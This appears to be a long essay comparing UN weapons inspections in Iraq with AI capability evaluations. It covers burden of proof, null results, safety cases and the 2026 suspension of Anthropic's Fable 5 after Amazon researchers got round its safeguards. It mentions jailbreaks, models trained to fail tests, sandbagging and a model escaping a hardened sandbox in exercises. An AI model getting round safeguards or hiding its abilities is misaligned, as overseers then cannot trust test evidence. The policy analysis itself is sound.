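SecureBio could repeat its test exactly, which the inspectors in Iraq could not do, so it was able to confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem with refusals in the updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A second auditor could check SecureBio's work by repeating the test on the same versions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly holds that auditors' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

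Companies have to preserve this advantage deliberately. Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors keep access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it, so that others can reproduce the results and the developer can't publish only its best runs. In the OpenAI incident, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't prompt this model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could study records of the model's actions, but they couldn't test whether it would act the same way again.

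## Who has to prove what?

Auditors rarely see everything they want to, so someone has to decide what to assume about the rest. Gaps in the evidence help the developer if outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous, but count against the developer if it has to prove that the model is safe. The Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq, which failed for years to prove that it had eliminated its banned weapons, even though this was largely true.

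### What the Security Council asked of Iraq

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms, gave Iraq 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of every banned weapon it held. Inspectors would check the declaration, visit any other sites they chose and supervise the destruction of the weapons. Paragraph 22 kept the embargo on Iraqi exports in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. Any permanent member can veto a Council decision, so the United States alone could keep the embargo in place. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of the UN inspection commission (UNSCOM), describes this paragraph in *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) as central to the political drama of the following years.

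The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that Iraq had reversed the plan by leaving inspectors to find what it should have declared. Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted to put the burden of proof back on Iraq and warned that inspectors "cannot know precisely what they have not found".

The Council largely agreed. It unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, finding Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations. The resolution gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and repeated the Council's warning of "serious consequences". Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration, which had to include even chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that Iraq said were unrelated to weapons. False statements or omissions "and" a failure to cooperate would be a further breach,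 wording that leaves it unclear whether an omission alone would be enough. The summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) treats any omission as a breach.

Iraq delivered more than 12,000 pages on 7 December, but inspectors found little new information in them, according to the United Nations (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* records that twelve days later Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, called gaps in the documents "another material breach". On his reading, such gaps were a breach whether or not Iraq had any weapons.

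### A true claim that Iraq could not prove

Iraq's difficulty began in 1991, when its leaders decided to admit only what foreign governments already knew and to destroy the rest in secret. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, reports that the leaders expected this to keep the inspections short. But most of the records were gone too, and Iraq hid some of the useful ones that survived. It hid documents that would have helped account for its missile fuel because they also showed that it had made its own oxidiser before the war.

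UNMOVIC finished *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* on 6 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The document sorts about 100 open questions into 29 groups. For each group, it gives Iraq's account, the reasons for doubting it and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter. UNMOVIC wanted to protect Iraq from any "moving of the goalposts", but admitted that it was often hard to list every kind of proof it might accept.

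Iraq could have met some of these demands. It had named fewer than 132 specialists from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's database held more than 325 from a single site. It had also failed to identify the suppliers of almost 500 missile imports. Other demands were probably impossible to meet. Iraq said it had destroyed its production records for botulinum toxin, and UNMOVIC conceded that without them there was "very little prospect" of verifying how much Iraq had made.

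The entry on anthrax shows how UNMOVIC came to treat unaccounted-for anthrax as probably still there. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres and said that production stopped at the end of 1990. UNMOVIC had credible information that Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more. Traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant pointed to production in January 1991, and the extra anthrax would have used about 140 kilograms of a growth medium. Iraq claimed to have lost 167 kilograms of that medium. UNMOVIC also doubted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its bulk anthrax at its main production plant that summer, because Iraq had probably moved the anthrax away before the war and was unlikely to have brought it back when inspectors might arrive at any moment. UNMOVIC therefore saw a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, and said that this anthrax "may still exist".

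Most of this reasoning was right. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* found that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of anthrax it never declared, and had secretly moved and dumped some of its stock. Only the last step was almost certainly wrong. Staff of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and were too afraid of the regime to say so. The Washington Times (2005) reported that a microbiologist who took part in the interrogations dated the dumping to July 1991. The Iraq Survey Group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax, although it couldn't prove that all of it was gone. UNMOVIC had good evidence that Iraq's account of the destruction was false, but Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax and lied about where.

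How much a missing record should count against someone depends on how likely an honest party would be to have it. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that Iraq had kept its stocks or destroyed them. If Iraq had kept them, it would fail to document their destruction, say, 95% of the time. If a disarmed state would normally fail only 20% of the time, Iraq's failure should raise the probability of hidden stocks to 83%. But a disarmed state that had destroyed its records might fail 90% of the time, in which case Iraq's failure should raise the probability only to 51%.

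According to Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, this meant that further revelations made the Council less likely to lift sanctions on Iraq, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995, officials behaved as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the subject, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. The CIA later concluded that the 1995 disclosures, which had made Iraq's claims harder to believe, were a genuine attempt to come clean.

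*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on this account but puts more of the blame on Washington. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, went further, saying that sanctions should not end just because Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein told advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". This explains Iraq's behaviour in the late 1990s well but the original concealment less well, because in the spring of 1991 Iraq had not yet tried full disclosure and could not know how the Council would respond.

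### Why developers should carry the burden

An AI developer is much better placed than Iraq was to carry a burden of proof. It holds the model and its earlier versions, the training data and the test records, and it employs the people who ran the tests, so it can produce the evidence more easily and completely than anyone else.

Requiring developers to show safety also gives them a reason to run better tests, because a null result from a poor test doesn't help them much. If outsiders have to show danger instead, developers benefit from short audits, small token budgets and missing tools, which all make a null result more likely. Similarly, drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it. Critics of drug regulation answer that patients die while they wait for good medicines. A regulator could cause similar harm by holding back a model that helps people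 find and fix security flaws.

The calculation about missing records suggests a limit on the developer's burden of proof. A regulator can fairly draw conclusions when a developer fails to supply information that any honest developer would have, such as token budgets, refusal rates or records of failed attempts. It should infer much less when the missing evidence is something nobody yet knows how to produce, such as proof that no prompt will ever bring out an ability.

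### How an argument from inability works

A developer can try to meet the burden of proof with a safety case. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a particular system in a particular setting won't create an unacceptable risk. The paper describes three kinds of argument: that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), and that it wouldn't try (trustworthiness). Null results are the main evidence for inability.

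Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the workflow behind most inability arguments. Applied to hacking, it goes like this:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model could do serious damage, such as breaking into a power company's network.
2. For each one, it designs a test task that the model would have to be able to do first, such as exploiting a software flaw that someone has already described.
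3. Testers try to get the model to do the task.
4. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards. If it fails every task, the developer concludes that the model lacks the dangerous ability and can go ahead.

The conclusion in the last step follows only if three assumptions hold. The list of dangers must be complete. The test tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them cannot cause the same harm another way. And the testers must have drawn out as much of the model's ability as the situation requires. As with upper bounds on capability, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse by people, where they think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions. For an AI system acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify the second and third, and they think the first would be substantially harder to justify than it is for misuse.

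If each of the three assumptions has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. The other 27% is the probability that the null result doesn't support the conclusion. It isn't the probability that the model is dangerous, because a model can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness fails. To be 95% sure of all three assumptions, a developer would need to be more than 98% sure of each.

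Developers make more assumptions when they use today's tests to clear the next model. They look for precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and expect to have time to react. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions in this approach, including that the precursors come first and that the gap before the dangerous skill appears is long enough for the next round of tests to catch them. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold would be 48%.

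Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They say developers should still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but nobody should cite those tests as evidence of safety. They argue that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate.

The first part of this proposal would take little effort and help a lot. A developer that had to write down "we assume that a model which can't design all ten viruses is not dangerous" would probably notice that an attacker might need only one. The demand to stop development is harder to accept, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified.

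### Can anyone prove a negative?

A duty to show that a model is safe amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to show it. Iraq's experience supports this objection. The UN Security Council never said how much evidence that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax would be enough, and the United States at times indicated that no amount would end the sanctions.

A regulator can ask for less than proof and set the standard in advance, so that a developer is able to meet it and everyone can see whether it has. For example, the regulator could require that testers fine-tune the model on expert solutions, give it at least twice the budget that the best-funded attacker on the regulator's list could afford, and show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds on fewer than 5% of tasks drawn from an agreed set. After the fine-tuning, 59 independent failures and no successes would meet the last condition.

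The inspectors did not always ask for certainty. UNMOVIC suggested steps to Iraq that it said might not bring "full certainty" but would raise confidence. In its entry on BZ, a drug that incapacitates people without killing them, UNMOVIC noted that Iraq could easily have hidden a stock, but judged that Iraq would have put its effort into more effective weapons. It asked only for the names of the compounds Iraq had studied. By December 1998, the IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues with Iraq. So Iraq had satisfied inspectors in one field, but it got no relief from the embargo because paragraph 22 covered all the banned weapons together.

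A developer can meet a stated standard for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability even if the model has it. The agreed tasks may not resemble a real attack, or the developer may have trained the model to fail them. A stated standard is also a much weaker answer when the concern is AI systems acting on their own. But a developer that can't show inability may still be able to show that its safeguards would contain the model, so a regulator that accepts either argument isn't imposing a ban.

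### "Cannot rule out"

Two developers have already acted as if the burden of proof were theirs. One of them, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, that uncertainty was enough reason to apply the protections.

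OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical ability in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

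By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it escaped from a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

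If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have worked on a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for another 25 days. That is a good argument for acting on doubt, though a single case can't show how often such doubts turn out to be justified. It also helped that OpenAI had strong results by early August. "Cannot rule out" can describe a model that is 5% likely to have crossed a threshold or one that is 80% likely, and neither announcement gave a probability. OpenAI also didn't say what result would have let it rule out Critical. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a developer is being very cautious or is late to admit something it mostly knows.

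### Separating the proof from the penalty

The burden of proof in Iraq's case is easier to compare with AI when divided into who must produce the evidence, what standard it must meet, and what happens if it falls short. Iraq and its critics often argued about these as if they were one question.

| Question | Iraq | OpenAI and Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | Iraq | OpenAI |
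| What standard must it meet? | A complete declaration, to the Council's satisfaction | OpenAI must be able to rule out the Critical level |
| What follows if it falls short? | Sanctions, then a threat of "serious consequences" | Stricter controls, delay and limited access |
| Who decides whether it falls short? | The Council, though the United States reserved the right to act alone | OpenAI |

The first answer carries over well from Iraq to AI because in both cases the party being inspected has the best evidence. The other answers have to be applied to AI more carefully.

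The standard of evidence should depend on the penalty. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $100 million in delays and lost business, and would avert $10 billion of harm if the model had a dangerous ability. They would be worth adopting if the probability that it had the ability exceeded 1%, which is the cost divided by the harm averted. If the only option were to cancel the model at a cost of $5 billion, the probability would have to exceed 50%. A developer should therefore add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, but a government needs far stronger evidence before it starts a war. Resolution 1441 threatened Iraq with the gravest penalty for a failure that it could hardly have avoided even if it had disarmed.

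The same calculation helps explain the disagreement over Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to stop development. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity will think even an expensive halt is worth it when the probability of that outcome is very low. Someone who expects smaller harms, or who thinks a halt would only hand the lead to a less careful developer, will want much more evidence first. They can agree that the developer has the burden of proof and still disagree about what should happen if the developer fails to meet it.

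Stricter safeguards are a milder penalty than Iraq faced. Iraq's economy shrank from $180 billion in 1990 to $20 billion in 1998, after a war and eight years of sanctions, and the invasion of 2003 could not be undone. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by some weeks. It also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed the Hugging Face break-in, not the finding about Astra. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

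Much of the harm from these safeguards falls on people other than the developer. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, so most defenders would have to wait. OpenAI can widen access later, but that wouldn't undo some losses in the meantime, such as those of a hospital that attackers broke into through a flaw Astra would have found.

Safeguards imposed because of doubt may also last longer than they should. The embargo on Iraq was formally reversible, but the UN Security Council kept most of it in place for 12 years. A developer or regulator that imposes such safeguards should say what evidence would justify removing them, and should ease them in stages as that evidence comes in, much as France and Russia proposed for Iraq. Otherwise a developer with a harmless model has little reason to pay for better tests.

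The two cases differ most in who judges the evidence. Iraq had to persuade governments that distrusted it. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests, decided it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and decided its safeguards were good enough for release. Its August announcement was against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But a party that judges its own case can always find that it has met its burden, so a duty to prove safety means little unless someone else can reject the proof. The outside review that Barnett and Thiergart propose would provide that check if the reviewers can see the private evidence and the developer can't overrule them.

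Putting the burden of proof on developers could also create a cheater's dilemma. A company that discovers a fault in last year's tests may keep quiet if it expects critics to treat the admission as proof that it can't be trusted. Regulators can reduce this risk by penalising an error less when the company reports it than when an auditor finds it. Executives also need to make it safe for staff to bring them bad news. The scientists who dumped anthrax near the palace hid it from their own government as well as from the UN. Similarly, a chief executive could sign a false safety case in good faith because the person who ran a faulty test was afraid to mention it.

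## Who presses to set negative findings aside, or to accept them?

People who judge evidence often have a stake in what it shows. By early 2003 the American and British governments were preparing for a war they justified mainly by Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction, so a report that inspectors had found none was unwelcome. An AI developer with a model ready for sale, by contrast, benefits when testers find nothing, because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards.

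### What became of the IAEA's findings

In early 2003 the IAEA rejected the two best-known pieces of evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents. American agencies had disagreed about the tubes since 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. The IAEA sided with the Department of Energy, but the CIA kept its view and told policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". These details come from the 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

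The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency saw no need, because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It scrutinized evidence against that judgment more closely. In January 2003 its contractors spun some of the tubes at high speed, and the first results suggested that they were too weak for a centrifuge. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors supplied corrected data in which the tubes were strong enough. The Department of Energy was unconvinced. The first test may well have been faulty, but when an agency rechecks mainly the results it dislikes, its evidence becomes biased toward the conclusion it favors.

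The Niger documents reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. State Department analysts told other agencies that month that they doubted the documents, but the CIA did not check whether they were genuine. In January it was still passing the uranium story to officials without mentioning the doubts, and Bush used a version of it, credited to British intelligence, in his State of the Union address. The IAEA recognised the forgery as soon as it had copies. One document gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The CIA then agreed that the documents were forged, but it withdrew its three reports on the deal only in early April, after the invasion had begun.

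Vice President Dick Cheney publicly rejected the IAEA's conclusion. On 16 March, nine days after Mohamed ElBaradei had reported no plausible sign of a revived programme, Cheney said on NBC's Meet the Press that Saddam Hussein "has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons" (AlterNet, *We Told You So*, 2005). He also said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. Even the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had said only that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and was unlikely to have a weapon before 2007. Cheney later said that he had misspoken about the weapons.

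The military timetable left little room for anyone to change their mind. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, found in 2016 that at the end of January the prime minister, Tony Blair, had accepted the American plan for military action by mid-March. The IAEA needed until about May or June to give the assurance it had promised, which was too late to affect the decision. By early March the United States was not prepared to let inspections continue, and the inquiry concluded that the two governments went to war before they had exhausted the diplomatic options. Supporters of the timetable could reply that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was on its border, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. That is a reason for a deadline, but it doesn't make the inspectors' results less informative.

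### What the inquiries found about political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor analysis and a lack of good information. Every analyst it interviewed on the subject denied bending a conclusion to please policymakers, and many could not see how they could have reached a different one. But the commission was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

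Some of the evidence the commission recorded fits poorly with its conclusion. A Department of Energy analyst said that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but also that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. After the invasion, two CIA analysts who pushed for a reassessment of Iraq's biological and chemical weapons had to leave their unit. The commission called this bad management. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), criticising the commission, argued that most people would see it as managers protecting an assessment that the White House had relied on heavily.

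The commission's finding is itself a null result. If officials had ordered analysts to change their conclusions, at least one of the many people interviewed would probably have said so. But an analyst who had leaned towards the welcome answer without being told to would deny it, perhaps sincerely. The interviews are therefore good evidence against direct orders but weak evidence against the subtler pressure that the Department of Energy analyst seemed to describe.

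In Britain, the Butler committee's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) also cleared politicians of deliberate distortion and called the blame collective, according to the Acronym Institute. But the committee criticised the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. PBS (2004) reported that the committee thought the dossier's language might have made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was. In a passage quoted by the Global Policy Forum, the committee also expressed "surprise" that neither policymakers nor intelligence agencies re-evaluated their sources in early 2003 as inspectors kept finding nothing.

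Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. Its *Executive Summary* blames an "ingrained belief" in Iraq's weapons, and judgments that relied too heavily on Iraq's past behaviour. British officials had not considered whether the threat of invasion might have changed Saddam Hussein's behaviour. On 17 March the chairman of the committee that assesses intelligence for the prime minister was still advising Blair that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, according to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*.

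The three inquiries differ partly because they asked different questions. The American commission asked whether policymakers had made analysts change their views. The British inquiries also examined how ministers presented the intelligence, and Chilcot's examined the decision to go to war.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied the case in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), doubted that political pressure was the main cause of the error. He noted that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had banned weapons. Given what analysts knew, he thought, the wrong conclusion was more plausible than the right one, and better analysis would mainly have made them less certain. The history of the tubes supports his view, because the CIA concluded in 2001 that they were for centrifuges, well before an invasion was in prospect. Political pressure is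 a poor explanation for the original belief, but a better one for why almost nobody reopened the question in 2003, when the policy stayed the same even though the evidence had changed.

### Treating an empty search as a sign of concealment

According to the WMD Commission, the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges became one that "literally could not be disproved", because analysts took evidence both for and against it as support. If Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they took that as a sign of a cover story. The CIA likewise suggested that it knew so little about Iraq's weapons partly because Iraq was good at hiding them.

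This reasoning gets the likelihood ratio wrong. If Iraq had no weapons, inspectors would find nothing almost every time, so an empty search can't be noticeably more likely if Iraq had hidden some. Someone who believed that Iraq could hide anything from anyone could consistently dismiss the inspections as worthless, but not grow more confident that it had weapons as inspectors kept finding nothing.

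A suspicion of deceit can weaken evidence without cancelling it. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges, then learned that they matched the declared rocket exactly. If tubes bought for rockets would match 90% of the time and tubes bought for centrifuges 5% of the time, the probability of centrifuges falls to 18%. A more suspicious analyst might think that Iraq, if it wanted centrifuges, would order matching tubes as a disguise half the time, even though they would make poor centrifuges. The probability should still fall to 69%. It stays at 80% only if a deceiver would order matching tubes as often as an honest buyer. These numbers are invented, but any analyst who dismissed the match as a cover story was implicitly assuming something close to that last case.

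### How much distrust was reasonable?

Analysts had good reasons to discount what the inspectors reported. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and a biological one until 1995, and American agencies had missed the full extent of both. In 2002 analysts worried about another surprise like the one in 1991. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* reports that Hans Blix, who led the inspections, told Chilcot's inquiry that in 2003 he too had felt that Iraq retained weapons. The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable to start by assuming the worst. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, it criticised analysts for turning that assumption into a premise they no longer tested.

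Iraq's record justified both a high starting probability and a low estimate of the chance that inspectors would find anything. The table uses a starting probability of 80% that Iraq had a particular kind of weapon or programme, and a false-alarm rate of zero.

| Chance that inspectors would have found it | Probability after they found nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 29% |

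If Iraq had chemical and biological stockpiles, the chance of discovering them may have been about 20% or 30%. An analyst who began 80% sure that they existed could therefore still have been about 75% sure in March 2003. That wouldn't have been unreasonable, but governments spoke with much more certainty.

The nuclear case was different. Even an analyst who cut the IAEA's chance of detection from 90% to 60%, to allow for Iraq's skill at concealment, should have lowered the probability of a nuclear program from 80% to 62% when inspectors found nothing. But the 80% depended largely on the tubes and, for the Department of Energy, partly on the Niger story. Because the tubes were probably meant for rockets and the Niger documents were forged, the analyst no longer had good grounds for starting at 80%. Starting at 40%, with the same 60% chance of detection, the analyst would have ended at 21%.

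Anyone deciding how much to discount the inspectors' negative findings should also have considered how Iraq had deceived inspectors before. Its nuclear deception in the 1980s relied on inspectors visiting only declared sites. By 2003 they could go anywhere, so the earlier failure was a poor guide to what they would miss. For the aluminum tubes to be part of a deception, Iraq would have had to choose rockets whose dimensions suited the disguise, then declare them five years before American agencies noticed the tube order. Iraq's skill at deceiving inspectors was also irrelevant to whether Niger's government had written the documents about uranium sales.

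Failed tips should have counted against the people who supplied them. Intelligence agencies had told UNMOVIC where some of the weapons might be. When inspectors followed a tip and found an empty building, that was weak evidence about Iraq as a whole, but fairly good evidence that the source was unreliable. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody drew the second conclusion. American agencies based almost everything they believed about mobile biological weapons factories on one defector, known as Curveball, who turned out to have invented his story. The CIA did not interview him until March 2004.

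### Why AI companies prefer a null result

AI developers have strong reasons to accept null results, because a model that stays below a threshold can go on sale sooner. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round before June 2026, had filed to sell shares to the public, and was competing with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. But commercial pressure doesn't always favour modest results, because a company that sells a model for finding security flaws wants customers to know how good it is. The most helpful results for a release show that the model falls short of the next threshold or that its safeguards work.

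Journalists have reported two cases at OpenAI in which a release date seemed to shorten testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to celebrate the launch before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas one had been given six months with GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

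Neither report shows that OpenAI reached a wrong conclusion, and both relied largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for question sets, which a computer can run in hours, but less convincing for tests with people. Automation could not have shortened the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 to a week, so a fixed launch date tends to rule out the tests that most closely resemble a real threat.

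Pressure can also affect a verdict after the tests are over, especially when a developer tests its own model and the result is ambiguous. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 5%. With a prior of 20%, a null result leaves a 5% probability of danger. Now suppose the company explains away 30% of the positive results, for instance by blaming a faulty grader. The sensitivity of the whole process falls to 56%, and the probability of danger after a reported null result rises to about 10%. This can happen without anyone lying, and some of the explanations may be correct. The bias comes from rechecking results only when they are unwelcome, as the CIA did with its spinning tubes.

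Outside testers have less at stake in a launch, but they usually need the developer's permission for their next test. METR's wish to stay on good terms with companies affected what it put in its pilot report. The two CIA analysts lost their positions for pressing a point after the war, and a tester who fears losing access might decide not to press one. Anthropic's October agreement with METR reduces this risk, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

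Competition puts a careful company at a greater disadvantage. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. A company with a null result doesn't have to decide whether to relax its requirements, which makes finding one more tempting.

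There is also good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, although this delayed the model. Anthropic declared in a document meant for investors that its automated-research threshold had been met. Companies sometimes say unwelcome things because they believe them, or because they expect to be blamed later if they don't. Pressure seems to affect evidence in much the same way in AI as it did in Iraq, with deadlines set before the results are in, extra scrutiny of unwelcome findings, and testers who have something to lose. But the most powerful parties in 2003 wanted a positive result, whereas AI developers usually want a null one.

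### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can push the other way in AI too. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either without a licence. The two were the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

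Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave little explanation in the letter ordering the suspension. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported a fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger but offered no evidence for it.

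An evaluation finding did play a part in the export-control order. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the treasury secretary the day before the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's attitude when the government raised the problem. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

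The finding was a positive result about safeguards, and nobody was claiming that the underlying model was bad at hacking, so this is not a straightforward case of a government dismissing a null result about capability. But the order overrode a different negative finding. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, outside testers and the American and British governments had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

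Whether Amazon's discovery contradicted that finding depends on how much capability it unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

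Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, because the other models were already on the market. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift. Amazon proved that Fable would do something its safeguards should have blocked, but not that Fable would do anything dangerous that other models couldn't.

The government's first reaction is easier to defend than the way it carried it out. On 12 June officials knew of a flaw in the safeguards around a model whose maker had called its hacking skills too dangerous for general release. They couldn't yet know how serious the flaw was, and a short pause to find out might well have been justified. But they gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which left little time to try the same prompts on weaker models. They also restricted Mythos 5, although a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to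 take a lightly guarded model away from partners using it for defence. The fear of foreign military use might justify that restriction, but no test of the model could confirm or refute that fear, because it depends on who gets access.

Political hostility may also have played a part. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which makes the stated reason less credible. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration had no similar quarrel with OpenAI, so officials were probably worried about the models as well as annoyed with Anthropic.

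The government reversed its decision much faster than it had over Iraq. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already strong when the government suspended the model. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming.

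### When suspicion of sandbagging would repeat the mistake

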